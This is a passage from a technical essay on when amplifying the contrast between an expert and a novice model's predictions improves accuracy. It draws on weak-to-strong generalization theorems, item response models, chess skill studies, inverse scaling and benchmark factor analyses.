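The best λ is about 0.7 and gains only three percentage points. At λ = 2, an answer to which the expert gave a probability of 0.01 ranks above the true one. The difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 decides the outcome, even though it matters little to either source's accuracy and, with human labelers, could come from a handful of votes.

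The original form of contrastive decoding ranks words by the ratio alone, as an infinite λ would. This is why the nonsense token "NetMessage" ranked first. Li and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, where a good token ranks too low. Their models split "unicorn" into two pieces, and after the first piece both models gave the second a probability of nearly 0.99. Its ratio was therefore close to 1, lower than that of many bad continuations.

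Their filter on improbable words deals with both problems. It would also remove the third answer from the table above, leaving the true answer with the highest ratio, so any positive λ would help. It does not help with the example that opened this section, where the expert gives the misleading answer the highest probability.

### Questions with two answers

If a question has only two answers and one of them is certainly true, a better expert is enough. Amplification adds λ times the contrast to the expert's log-odds, so it raises the true answer's probability exactly when the expert assigns that answer more probability than the novice does. There is no second wrong answer whose probability could rise instead. When the expert meets this condition, every positive λ helps, and a larger λ helps more.

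Overshooting becomes possible when the truth is a probability. Suppose 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, while the novice predicts 50% and the expert 60%. The difference between the predictions points in the right direction, and λ = 1.1 gives almost exactly 70%, but a much larger λ overshoots. If only 55% had the disease, the expert's prediction would already be too high.

The rule for a single question doesn't carry over to averages. Suppose the expert assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30 to the true answers to two questions, and the novice assigns 0.60 and 0.40. The expert's average KL divergence is 0.61 and the novice's is 0.71. Amplification with λ = 1 changes the expert's probabilities to 0.9998 and 0.22, which raises the average divergence to 0.77, worse than the novice's. The expert's original lead comes from the first question, where amplification can add almost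 nothing, so the gain there is too small to offset the loss on the second.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how the difference between expert and novice can fail to point toward the truth. It examined models that answer whether a given object appears in a picture. The novice was the same model with a handicap, such as noise added to the picture or a misleading instruction. The handicap was meant to make the novice even more prone to report absent objects, so that the contrast would suppress these errors.

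The researchers took the questions that the model answered "yes" and compared its false answers with its correct ones. With the noisy picture as novice, the chance that the contrast lowered a random false "yes" more than a random correct one was 0.523, where 0.5 means no relationship. A version whose novice saw only the least informative parts of the picture scored higher, at 0.691. But on average this version made the false answers more likely, raising the log-odds of "yes" by 1.61 when the object was absent and by 3.11 when it was present, because its novice gave "yes" lower odds than the expert did in both cases.

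The same methods had appeared to improve image captions. Bendre and colleagues traced most of that improvement to the filter that removes improbable words, which makes the model choose its most probable words more often. When they replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, the captions scored as well or better. A benchmark gain is therefore weak evidence that the contrast helps unless someone has tested the filter alone.

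### When a student must beat its teacher by enough

Theorems come close to guaranteeing the condition in one setting, the weak-to-strong training of Burns and colleagues, where the strong student is the expert, E, and its weaker teacher is the novice, N.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered a student that picks, from a fixed set of predictors, the one with the smallest mean squared difference from the teacher's labels. They assumed that the set contains the truth and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two predictors in the set also belongs to it. They proved that

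teacher's error ≥ student's error + misfit

where the errors are mean squared errors and the misfit is the mean squared difference between student and teacher. This is the same as saying that the error slope is at least 1.

To see why, move the student's predictions a small fraction t of the way toward the truth. Convexity keeps the result in the set, so it can't be closer to the teacher than the student already is. Its mean squared distance from the teacher is

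misfit + 2t × average of (Y − E)(E − N) + t² × average of (Y − E)²

If the average in the middle were negative, a small enough t would bring this below the misfit, which is impossible. So the student's remaining error points, on average, in the direction from teacher to student, or at worst at a right angle to it.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to probabilities. Under the same two assumptions,

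KL(Y, N) ≥ KL(Y, E) + KL(E, N)

The terms and their order match the amplification condition exactly. But the theorem applies only if the student minimizes KL(E, N), which averages over the student's own answers. It doesn't cover ordinary training on the teacher's probabilities, which minimizes KL(N, E). Yao and colleagues independently proved essentially the same inequality. In their experiments, students trained to minimize KL(E, N) were more accurate than conventionally trained ones in all 12 comparisons, though accuracy doesn't show whether the inequality held.

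Neither theorem covers amplification, which means starting at the teacher's prediction, passing the student's and going a little further. The justification for doing so is inferred from the inequalities, and the inference requires them to be strict. Suppose a student may predict only numbers of zero or more, and the teacher predicts −2. The closest permitted prediction is 0. If the truth is 3, a small step past the student's prediction moves toward it, but if the truth is 0, any step past the student's prediction overshoots.

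The most common application also produces equality. When the student fits only a linear final layer to the teacher's numerical labels, its set of predictors extends without limit in every direction it contains. The student could then move away from the truth as freely as toward it, so the middle term in the proof must be exactly zero, which makes the error slope 1 and the best λ 0. In simulations with linear final layers, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain over the teacher matched the misfit almost exactly. This result supports their theorem well, but it also implies that going past the student would have gained almost nothing.

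### Where the guarantee breaks down

On real data the inequality often fails. Charikar and colleagues trained students on labels from eight teachers to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. In all eight cases the student's error, which ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, was larger than the teacher's error minus the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17. The error slope was therefore below 1, so a small step back toward the teacher would have been better than a step past the student.

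Mulgund and Pabbaraju found the same pattern with probabilities. They used a small GPT-2 model to teach larger ones on four language tasks, and an older image classifier to teach newer ones on two image tasks. The students had lower losses than their teachers, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. By the condition derived above, amplifying past these students would have made their probabilities worse.

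The researchers attributed much of the shortfall to the assumption that the set contains the truth. Even students trained on correct labels still had a substantial test loss, so the truth was not among the predictors available to them. When they measured losses against the predictions of the best such student instead of the correct labels, gain and misfit agreed much more closely.

Convexity fails for ordinary classifiers too. They compute a linear score for each answer and convert the scores into probabilities, and averaging the probabilities of two classifiers usually gives probabilities that no single classifier of this kind can produce. For example, one classifier's probability might climb from near 0 to near 1 around x = −5 and another's around x = 5. Their average climbs twice, levelling off at about one half in between, but a single classifier's probability can climb only once. Mulgund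 and Pabbaraju worked around this by training a weighted average of up to 100 output layers, which leaves an error term that shrinks as the number of layers grows.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped both assumptions, but their inequality has a residual term that depends on the student's unknown distance from the truth. The residual vanishes if the student matches a suitable average of all the teachers that could have led to it. But in that case the inequality becomes an equality when averaged over teachers, and amplification again gives no improvement.

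Sometimes it is better to move away from the student's predictions. In ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large coefficients, *self-distillation* means fitting a student to the predictions of a teacher of the same kind and then combining the two. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that the best weight on the student is negative when the teacher's penalty was too strong. That penalty has already shrunk the teacher's coefficients too far, and the student's own penalty shrinks them further. Limiting the coefficients defines a convex set, but that set can exclude the truth.

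*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies the same combination when the student learns from new, unlabeled cases. It proves that no number of teacher predictions on such cases can determine the best weight, but that a small independent set of correctly labeled cases is enough to estimate it.

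## Checking that skill runs along one scale

The intuition behind monotone skill is that a source that knows more about a subject should be more likely to answer any given question about it correctly. Amplification needs only monotone skill when a question has two possible answers, one of them certainly true. Monotone skill is not enough when there are more possible answers, and it also fails to hold more often than one might expect.

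Three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest, *ranking*, is that we can order the sources, for example by the share of questions they answer correctly. *Monotone skill* adds that the right answer's probability rises with rank on every question, not only on average. The strongest, *fastest gain*, is that from novice to expert, the right answer's probability grows by a factor at least as large as any wrong answer's.

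That factor is the ratio e / n. The ratios average to exactly 1 when weighted by the novice's probabilities, so the largest is at least 1. If the right answer has the largest ratio, the expert gives it at least as much probability as the novice does, so fastest gain on every question implies monotone skill. The reverse is not true, because in the example that opened the previous section, the right answer gained but a wrong one gained faster.

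Amplification needs fastest gain because it multiplies the odds of the right answer against each wrong answer by (r / s)^λ, where r is the right answer's ratio and s is the wrong answer's. If r is at least as large as every s, no positive λ lowers any of these odds, so none can make the right answer less probable. If one wrong answer has a larger ratio, every positive λ lowers the right answer's odds against it, and a large enough λ makes that wrong answer more probable than the right one. A small λ may still raise the right answer's probability, provided that the right answer gains more from the other wrong answers than it loses to this one.

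### An example with three grades of skill

Suppose the right answer to a question is A. The first three rows below show how people at three skill levels choose among the answers, and the remaining rows show how amplification changes the experts' prediction.

| | A (true) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Intermediates | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Experts | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
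| Experts against novices, λ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | <0.01 |
| Experts against novices, λ = 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 | <0.01 |
| Experts against intermediates, λ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Experts against intermediates, λ = 2 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Most novices wrongly choose C. Intermediates have learned to reject C, but many of them choose B instead, and some experts still do. The share choosing the right answer, A, rises at every step up in skill, so monotone skill holds. But from novices to experts, A's share doubles while B's triples, so fastest gain fails. Amplifying against the novices with λ = 1 lowers A from 0.60 to 0.57, and with λ = 2, B becomes the top answer. Even the best λ, about 0.25, raises A by less than one percentage point.

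B's share falls by a third from intermediates to experts, and the same λ = 1 raises A to 0.80. The experts are the same in both cases, so the choice of novice decides the outcome.

O'Brien and Lewis found that a novice too similar to the expert made results worse. In this example, the problem is that the novice is too far behind and does not yet make the mistake that experts still make. C is the novices' most common error, but experts rarely make it, so moving further from C gains little. Results would be worst for someone who had only novices and intermediates. Amplifying the intermediates' prediction against the novices' with λ = 1 would raise B from 0.45 to 0.81 and cut A from 0.35 to 0.16.

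### Guttman scales and the Rasch model

Psychologists who design tests have standard forms of ranking and monotone skill. The strict form of ranking is a Guttman scale, in which the questions run from easy to hard and anyone who answers one correctly also answers every easier one correctly. With three questions, only four of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers can occur, one for each total score, so we can tell from a person's score exactly which questions they got right.

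Real people slip and guess. The Rasch model, named after Georg Rasch, therefore works with probabilities:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

Higher ability raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question, which guarantees monotone skill. If experts' ability is 1.39 higher than novices', then 80% of experts correctly answer a question that 50% of novices do, and 50% of experts correctly answer a question that 20% of novices do.

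The model also implies that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Researchers usually test this by ranking the questions by the share of right answers within each group and looking for questions whose rank differs between groups. This can miss a question on which novices do better than experts. Suppose novices score 80%, 60% and 10% on three questions, and experts score 90%, 50% and 20%. The ranking is the same for both groups, even though novices do better on the second question. Comparing log-odds would reveal the difference, because the experts' log-odds are 0.81 higher on the first and third questions but 0.41 lower on the second. A finer test, for *differential item functioning*, checks whether people from different groups who have the same overall ability also have the same chance of answering a given question correctly.

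Both models record only whether an answer was right. In the three-grade example, they would use the shares 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60, which show no sign of a problem, and would lose the movement from C to B. Fastest gain depends on that movement, so a test of it has to keep the wrong answers separate, as the nominal response model does by giving each answer its own line.

### Tabulating the answers by grade

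The check uses questions with trusted answers. It tabulates the share of each skill grade that chooses each answer, and flags every wrong answer whose share rises with skill. This catches every violation of fastest gain between two grades, because an answer with a larger ratio than all the others must have risen. Some flags will be harmless. A wrong answer that goes from 0.10 to 0.12 while the right one goes from 0.30 to 0.60 is flagged, but its ratio is only 1.2, compared with 2 for the right answer.

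Small groups make the table unreliable. With 100 people in each grade, the standard error of the difference between B's 10% and 30% is about 5.5 percentage points, so the rise is clear. With ten people in each grade it is about 17 points, and the rise could easily be luck. A table covering hundreds of questions will also contain some rises that are due to chance.

If better predictors choose a supposedly wrong answer more often, the answer key may be mistaken and should be checked first. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, point out that swapping the labels on simple true-or-false questions would almost certainly make better models score worse. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examines 27 test items on which every text-generating model in its panel disagreed with the reference answer. In several math items, both candidate answers were correct,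 and the preferred one differed only in its formatting.

The grades should come from measured accuracy, since credentials can mislead. In an online task with images of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* found that medical students performed best, while the 54 doctors, only one of whom was a dermatologist, did no better than people with no medical experience. A contrast that treated the doctors as experts and the students as novices would have reversed their actual ranking.

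### Experts' own mistakes

Chess allows an unusually clean test of monotone skill, because computers have worked out the best possible result for every position with at most six pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) collected 24.6 million decisions in such positions from amateur games played online. They counted a move as a blunder if it made the player's best possible result worse. They measured skill by Elo rating, which is calculated from a player's past results.

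Overall, the blunder rate fell smoothly as ratings rose. Some positions had occurred thousands of times, so the researchers could also plot the rate for each of those positions separately. In several of the most common ones, the rate hardly changed with rating, and in several others stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples they gave of such reversals, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so a stronger player had no strategic reason to give up the win. These positions show that monotone skill can fail on individual questions even when ranking holds very well, but they don't show how common such failures are.

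Knowledge can cause mistakes. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, asked strong chess players to find the shortest win in a position with two ways to force checkmate, a famous pattern that takes five moves and a less familiar one that takes three. All the grandmasters found the shortest win, as did half of the international masters, 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters, the weakest group. When the researchers moved one piece so that the famous pattern no longer worked, every player who had missed the shorter solution found it. The researchers compared these results with those of weaker players who saw only the altered position, and estimated that the familiar solution had lowered the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations below them in skill.

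Within this group, higher-ranked players chose the right answer more often, so amplifying the difference between grandmasters and candidate masters would shift predictions toward it. Amplifying the difference between candidate masters and beginners could instead shift predictions toward the famous pattern. Beginners who have never seen that pattern are unlikely to choose it, so its share probably rises from beginners to candidate masters before it falls among grandmasters, like B's share in the example. The experiment didn't test this, because the weaker players never saw the position with both solutions.

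Asking experts to identify such questions in advance may not work either. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 strong players, who guessed on average that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

In *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) found that people with intermediate medical training remembered more of a patient's case than either novices or experts did. The effect disappeared when they limited the time to study the case. They attribute the effect to students working through the details, while experts condense them into broader concepts.

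This "intermediate effect" concerns memory, whereas diagnosis improves more steadily with expertise. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) reports a close replication of the experiment with medical students and internists, in which the effect did not appear and diagnostic accuracy rose with expertise. *The intermediate effect in clinical case recall is present in musculoskeletal physiotherapy* reports that recall among 40 participants did peak in the middle grade, but the quality of their diagnoses rose from each grade to the next. *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect* (2000) similarly reports that neurologists diagnosed heart and lung cases, which were outside their specialty, more accurately than students did.

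The intermediate effect is therefore poor evidence that experts' diagnoses go wrong where intermediates' don't. But if someone trained a model on written case summaries, the contrast between experts and intermediates could teach the model to leave out details. Since the diagnostic results are averages over a handful of cases, they can't rule out reversals on individual cases.

### Chess models that take a player's rating

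A network trained on chess games by players of many ratings can predict what players of different strengths would do in the same position. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) introduces such a model and tests it on 100,000 positions. In 27% of them, the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the rating given to the model. In a further test, for about 22% of positions, the model predicted a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every higher rating.

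A single small dip anywhere along the rating scale disqualifies a position, and some dips are errors in the network's predictions, so the 27% figure does not mean that stronger players do worse in the other 73% of positions. A user comparing one expert with one novice needs only those two to be in the right order.

The training method made a large difference. The original Maia was nine separately trained networks, one for each rating level, and its predictions rose steadily in only 1% of the same positions. Each network had its own random errors, which looked like effects of skill. This favors getting expert and novice predictions from one network with skill tags, as long as the network uses the tags. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a model whose moves barely improved or worsened when users changed the rating.

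Even an accurate rating doesn't describe a player completely. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the original Maia, calls the single rating scale robust in practice but suggests that players with the same rating may differ in ways that better models could detect.

A model can also represent ratings as points on a line that extends past the best players. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), represents each rating as a weighted mix of a learned "weak" input and a learned "strong" one, with all the weight on the strong input at 3000. A rating of 3500 would give 1.2 times the strong input minus 0.2 times the weak one. This is amplification with λ = 0.2, applied to the network's input instead of its predictions, and it might not produce better moves.

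Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tried a similar step inside a network. He trained two small language models to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games. He averaged a model's internal activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a "skill vector". He derived another skill vector from a classifier trained to tell strong players from weak ones. The table shows the models' win rates against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, over 5,000 games in each condition.

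| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The large gains came after random opening moves. Karvonen suggests that such an opening resembles a game between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves, and the skill vector corrects for this. From the standard position, the gains were only 3 to 5 percentage points. The players in the training games had an average rating of 1,690, which Karvonen considered above the models' own level. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can contain a usable direction of skill, but most of the improvement probably came from moving toward the level of the better players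 in the data rather than beyond it. When he pushed the models too far in this direction, they produced illegal moves and random characters.

### Larger language models that did worse

The best-known cases of larger language models doing worse than smaller ones, a pattern called *inverse scaling*, come from a contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find such tasks. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. One winning task asked models to repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios". Small models usually copied it, while larger ones more often corrected it to "priors". Wrong answer keys were not the explanation, because human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the sampled answers in every winning task.

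McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. Larger models sometimes repeated memorized text instead of following the instructions, or imitated bad reasoning in their training data. In other tasks, they solved an easier problem that resembled the real one, or followed correct but misleading examples.

Some of the trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. Adding a single solved example to the prompt made the four falling trends U-shaped or flat.

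Their tentative explanation is that these tasks contain a distractor. Small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models learn to do the distracting one, and large models learn to ignore it. If so, amplifying a medium-sized model against a small one would push the answer toward the distractor, while amplifying a large model against a medium-sized one would push it away. On several of the U-shaped tasks, the largest model still did no better than the smallest, so contrasting those two would have helped little. These models are far weaker than those of 2026, which may no longer struggle with these particular tasks. But the explanation would apply to any question that takes some skill to misread and more skill to read correctly.

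### Does one ability explain benchmark scores?

Recent studies have examined how much of the variation in models' scores a single general ability can explain. They use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that account for the correlations among test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzes 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance.

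Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, reached a similar figure with 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations with scores on all of them. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one. When Zhu fitted three, the first held 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. But the three factors together better predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, they explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for a simple average of the other scores. That advantage held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, so the evidence for additional abilities is modest.

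Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study that found separate factors for language modeling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most shared variance, at 33%. Zhu notes that the number of factors depends heavily on the rule used to choose it.

The general factor also correlates with release date. When Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no drop. The single scale may partly reflect newer models being better at nearly everything, in which case it would be less informative about an expert and a novice released at the same time.

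This evidence strongly supports ranking, but a benchmark score averages over many questions and can hide reversals on individual ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) correlates models' results on single questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with their total scores on the rest of the test. For one question the correlation was 0.84. For two others it was near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these questions. These correlations use only whether each answer was right or wrong, so they can't test fastest gain. Testing that requires tabulating which wrong answers the stronger models choose.

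## Checking that log-probabilities change in a straight line with skill

A table of answers by grade shows which answers become more likely from novice to expert. Amplification also assumes a log-linear form, in which each answer's log-probability continues along the same straight line past the expert. Testing this assumption takes at least three sources, because a straight line can always be drawn through the two points from a single expert and novice.

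### Bock's nominal response model

The log-linear form comes from a 1972 model of multiple-choice tests by Bock, in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability*. It gives every answer k its own slope a and intercept c. For a person of skill θ,

probability of answer k = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / (sum of the same expression over all answers)

The intercept measures how attractive the answer is at θ = 0, and the slope measures how that attractiveness changes with skill. Only differences between slopes matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged after the division. With two answers, this becomes an ordinary logistic model, as Stata's manual page *irt nrm* notes. The Rasch model is the special case in which skill has the same effect on every question.

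Now take an expert of skill θ_E and a novice of skill θ_N. The contrast for answer k is aₖ(θ_E − θ_N) plus a constant common to all answers. Adding λ times the contrast to the expert's log-probability gives, up to another such constant,

aₖ(θ_E + λ(θ_E − θ_N)) + cₖ

This is the model's prediction for a hypothetical person of skill θ_E + λ(θ_E − θ_N). At λ = 1, that person is as far above the expert as the expert is above the novice. In the example below, answers A, B and C have slopes 2, 1 and 0 and intercepts 0, 1 and 1.

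| | Skill | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Expert | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Amplified, λ = 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Amplified, λ = 2 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

As skill rises, the probability of the answer with the steepest slope approaches 1. If A is the right answer, amplification works very well. If B is right, λ = 1 cuts its probability from 0.42 to 0.26, even though the log-linear form holds perfectly. In that case, the hypothetical person really would choose A, the wrong answer. So the right answer's probability approaches 1 only if it has the steepest slope, which is the same condition as fastest gain.

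B's share is the same for the novice and the expert, but it peaks at 0.45 halfway between them. Segado, Adair and colleagues (2025) explain in *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* that any answer whose slope lies between those of two others rises and then falls in this way, and that such curves are common in real tests. The log-linear form therefore allows a wrong answer to be most popular among people of intermediate skill.

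If log-probabilities change in a straight line with skill, the odds between two answers can't change direction as skill increases, because the logarithm of the odds also follows a straight line. In the previous section's example with three grades of skill, B was a third as popular as A among novices, 1.3 times as popular among intermediates and half as popular among experts. These odds rise and then fall, so no choice of skill levels for the three groups can put their logarithms on a straight line.

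### How well the model fits people and language models

Bock reported an excellent fit on twenty vocabulary questions. Knowing which wrong answers people chose made ability estimates substantially more precise below the median but made little difference above it. If that is typical, the wrong answers of two strong groups may be little help in telling which group is stronger.

In one smell test, the right answer to an item may not have the steepest slope. *Improving olfactory assessment* (Tolomeo, Ceraudo and colleagues, 2026) fitted Bock's model to 379 people who sniffed scented pens and chose among four labels. For the leather pen, the slope was 3.06 for "grass" and 3 for "leather". In the fitted model, a person of average ability chooses leather 58% of the time and grass 23%. For a person one standard deviation higher, the figures are 67% and 28%. If we treat these two people as novice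 and expert, λ = 1 gives 68% and 30%, so further skill barely raises the probability of choosing leather.

Taken literally, the slopes imply that grass would overtake leather, but only at about 16 standard deviations above average skill. But the 95% confidence interval for the grass slope runs from 2.1 to 4. With the other values unchanged, a slope of 4 would make grass overtake leather less than one standard deviation above average, while a slope of 2.1 would make the probability of grass shrink toward zero as skill increased. Data from nearly 400 people are not enough to determine which label would be most probable as skill increased without limit.

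A single skill scale may also be too simple. Segado and colleagues analyzed about 10,000 students' answers to a physics test, the Force Concept Inventory, with a version of Bock's model that allows several kinds of ability. They found one broad dimension that closely tracked the total score and thirteen narrower ones, each tied to a small set of wrong answers. The two narrower dimensions they discuss matched known misconceptions about mechanics. In this version of the model, amplification still continues the line from novice to expert, but along every dimension on which the two differ, so it also strengthens any misconception that the experts hold more strongly than the novices do.

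Pooling people into groups also bends the lines. Suppose half the people in a group have a 50% chance of answering a two-choice question correctly, and the other half have a 90% chance. If each step of training adds exactly 1 to everyone's log-odds, the log-odds of the group's pooled vote rise by 0.86 on the first step and 0.93 on the second. This distortion is small, but it grows as people within a group become more unequal in skill.

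*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on language models so far. It fitted Bock's model to 189 language models' answers to 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. The fitted model correctly predicted a language model's preferred answer in 67% of cases left out of the fit, compared with 64% for the best methods that record only whether an answer is right. An extended version reached 71% by also allowing for how sharp each language model's preferences are, which answer positions it favors, and how it guesses when a question is too hard.

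The plain model's skill estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a leaderboard based on human preferences, lower than the 0.87 for simple accuracy. The extended version's estimates reached 0.92. So the straight lines carry information about language models, but differences unrelated to skill distort them.

Those differences also affect the contrast. If two models have the same knowledge but one assigns more extreme probabilities, treating that one as the expert makes amplification favor the options both already rate as likely. If the novice favors the option listed first more than the expert does, amplification penalizes that option regardless of its content. A user can reduce this position effect by shuffling the order of the options and averaging the results.

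Fei and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers to each question are the most likely choice at some level of skill. Many recent benchmarks average more than one, so some questions must have at least two wrong answers that are the most likely choice at different levels. On those questions, amplifying the difference between a weak model and a still weaker one could move the weak model from one wrong answer to another.

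### Contrastive decoding as a prediction of a larger model

Chang and colleagues proved a version of the same result with model size instead of skill. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, which equals the token's log-probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. Their theorem assumes that every token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, and that the novice's temperature T is above 1. Under these assumptions, contrastive decoding produces the logits of a larger, hypothetical model at a different temperature.

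To prove it, write E and N for the two models' logits and rearrange the contrastive formula:

E − N/T = (1 − 1/T)E + (1/T)(E − N)

= (1 − 1/T) × [E + (E − N)/(T − 1)]

The expression in square brackets is the amplified prediction with λ = 1/(T − 1). If logits are linear in log size, moving λ times the contrast past the expert is the same as moving λ times the gap in log size past it. The bracket therefore holds the logits of a model of size

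expert's size × (expert's size / novice's size)^(1/(T − 1))

The factor (1 − 1/T) in front amounts to the overall temperature of T/(T − 1) listed in the introduction's table of formulas.

Chang and colleagues' main pair came from the Pythia family and had 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, a ratio of about 99.

| Novice temperature T | λ | Size of the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/9 | 11.5 billion |
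| 4 | 1/3 | 32 billion |
| 2 | 1 | 680 billion |
| 4/3 | 3 | 6,600 trillion |

As T approaches 1, the size grows without limit. The table helps check whether a proposed λ is reasonable. A trend observed between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters might well continue to 32 billion, but there is little reason to trust it at 6,600 trillion.

The theorem suggests why contrastive decoding usually works better with a much smaller novice. For a given T, a wider size gap implies a larger hypothetical model, and a trend measured over a wider range supports a longer extrapolation. The theorem also suggests why the two models should come from one family. If they learned from different text, the contrast also reflects differences between the texts. In Chang and colleagues' example, a novice that mentions Biden more often than the expert would push the output toward Trump, even in a sentence about who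 was president in 2020–2024.

Even when both models come from the same family, the contrast can lower accuracy. *EpiCoDe* (2025) reports experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2 family as the expert and 1.5-billion-parameter versions as the novice. The contrast sometimes helped, but in two runs on math problems accuracy fell from about 57% to about 16%.

### Obvious blindness

A straight line in log-probability can't level off as an answer approaches certainty. Chang and colleagues call one result of this "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a simple question point to "Bees", which even a tiny model predicts. The larger model also gives some probability to "Invertebrates". The contrast between the two models then ranks "Invertebrates" first, even though many invertebrates can't fly, as the clues require.

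To see how this happens with made-up numbers, suppose both models give "Bees" a probability of 0.60, while "Invertebrates" rises from 0.005 in the novice to 0.08 in the expert. With λ = 1, the products before renormalization are 0.60 for "Bees" and 0.08 × (0.08 / 0.005) = 1.28 for "Invertebrates", which makes "Invertebrates" more than twice as likely. The usual filter wouldn't remove it, because 0.08 is more than a tenth of 0.60. Under the log-linear form, a model 99 times larger would make the same choice, but the probability more plausibly rose because the expert had learned that the answer is possible, and would then level off.

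The same thing happens in ordinary text. When Chang and colleagues applied the contrast with T = 1 to the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden", the probability of the correct next token was close to zero at every position, because the novice could predict it too.

With only two answers, amplification can pick the wrong one even when the expert gives the right answer only slightly less probability than the novice does. Suppose the novice gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the expert gives it 0.8. Amplification lowers this to 0.64 at λ = 1 and 0.44 at λ = 2, so at λ = 2 the wrong answer comes out ahead although both sources favored the right one. Extrapolating in a straight line assumes that the probability would keep falling with greater skill. On an easy question, the drop from 0.9 to 0.8 is more likely to be noise, or a sign that experts think of exceptions. If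 the probabilities are vote shares from groups of 20 people, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

### A curve that levels off

Chang and colleagues' remedy was to replace the straight line with a curve that levels off. For a token whose probability falls as models grow, they used

p(s) = p∞ + a × exp(−b(s − d))

where s is the logarithm of model size, p∞ is the probability that an infinitely large model would give, and a, b and d describe how fast the curve approaches it. Each equal step in s removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to p∞. For a token whose probability rises, they fitted the curve to 1 − p. They used the models between the smallest and the largest to see how the curve bends.

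Running every model in a family for each word would be slow, so they retrained the smallest model on a million lines of Wikipedia to make the usual contrast between it and the expert give p∞. This takes no more compute to run than ordinary contrastive decoding.

The table shows perplexity, a measure of error that is lower when the right answer gets more probability. A perplexity of 5 means the right answer typically got a probability of one fifth. The LAMBADA task is to predict the last word of a passage, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and QASC has science questions that the models answered with or without the relevant facts in the prompt. Both methods used the T that worked best on each test.

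| Test | 6.9-billion model | Ordinary contrast | Curve that levels off | 12-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
| QASC with facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| QASC without facts | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |

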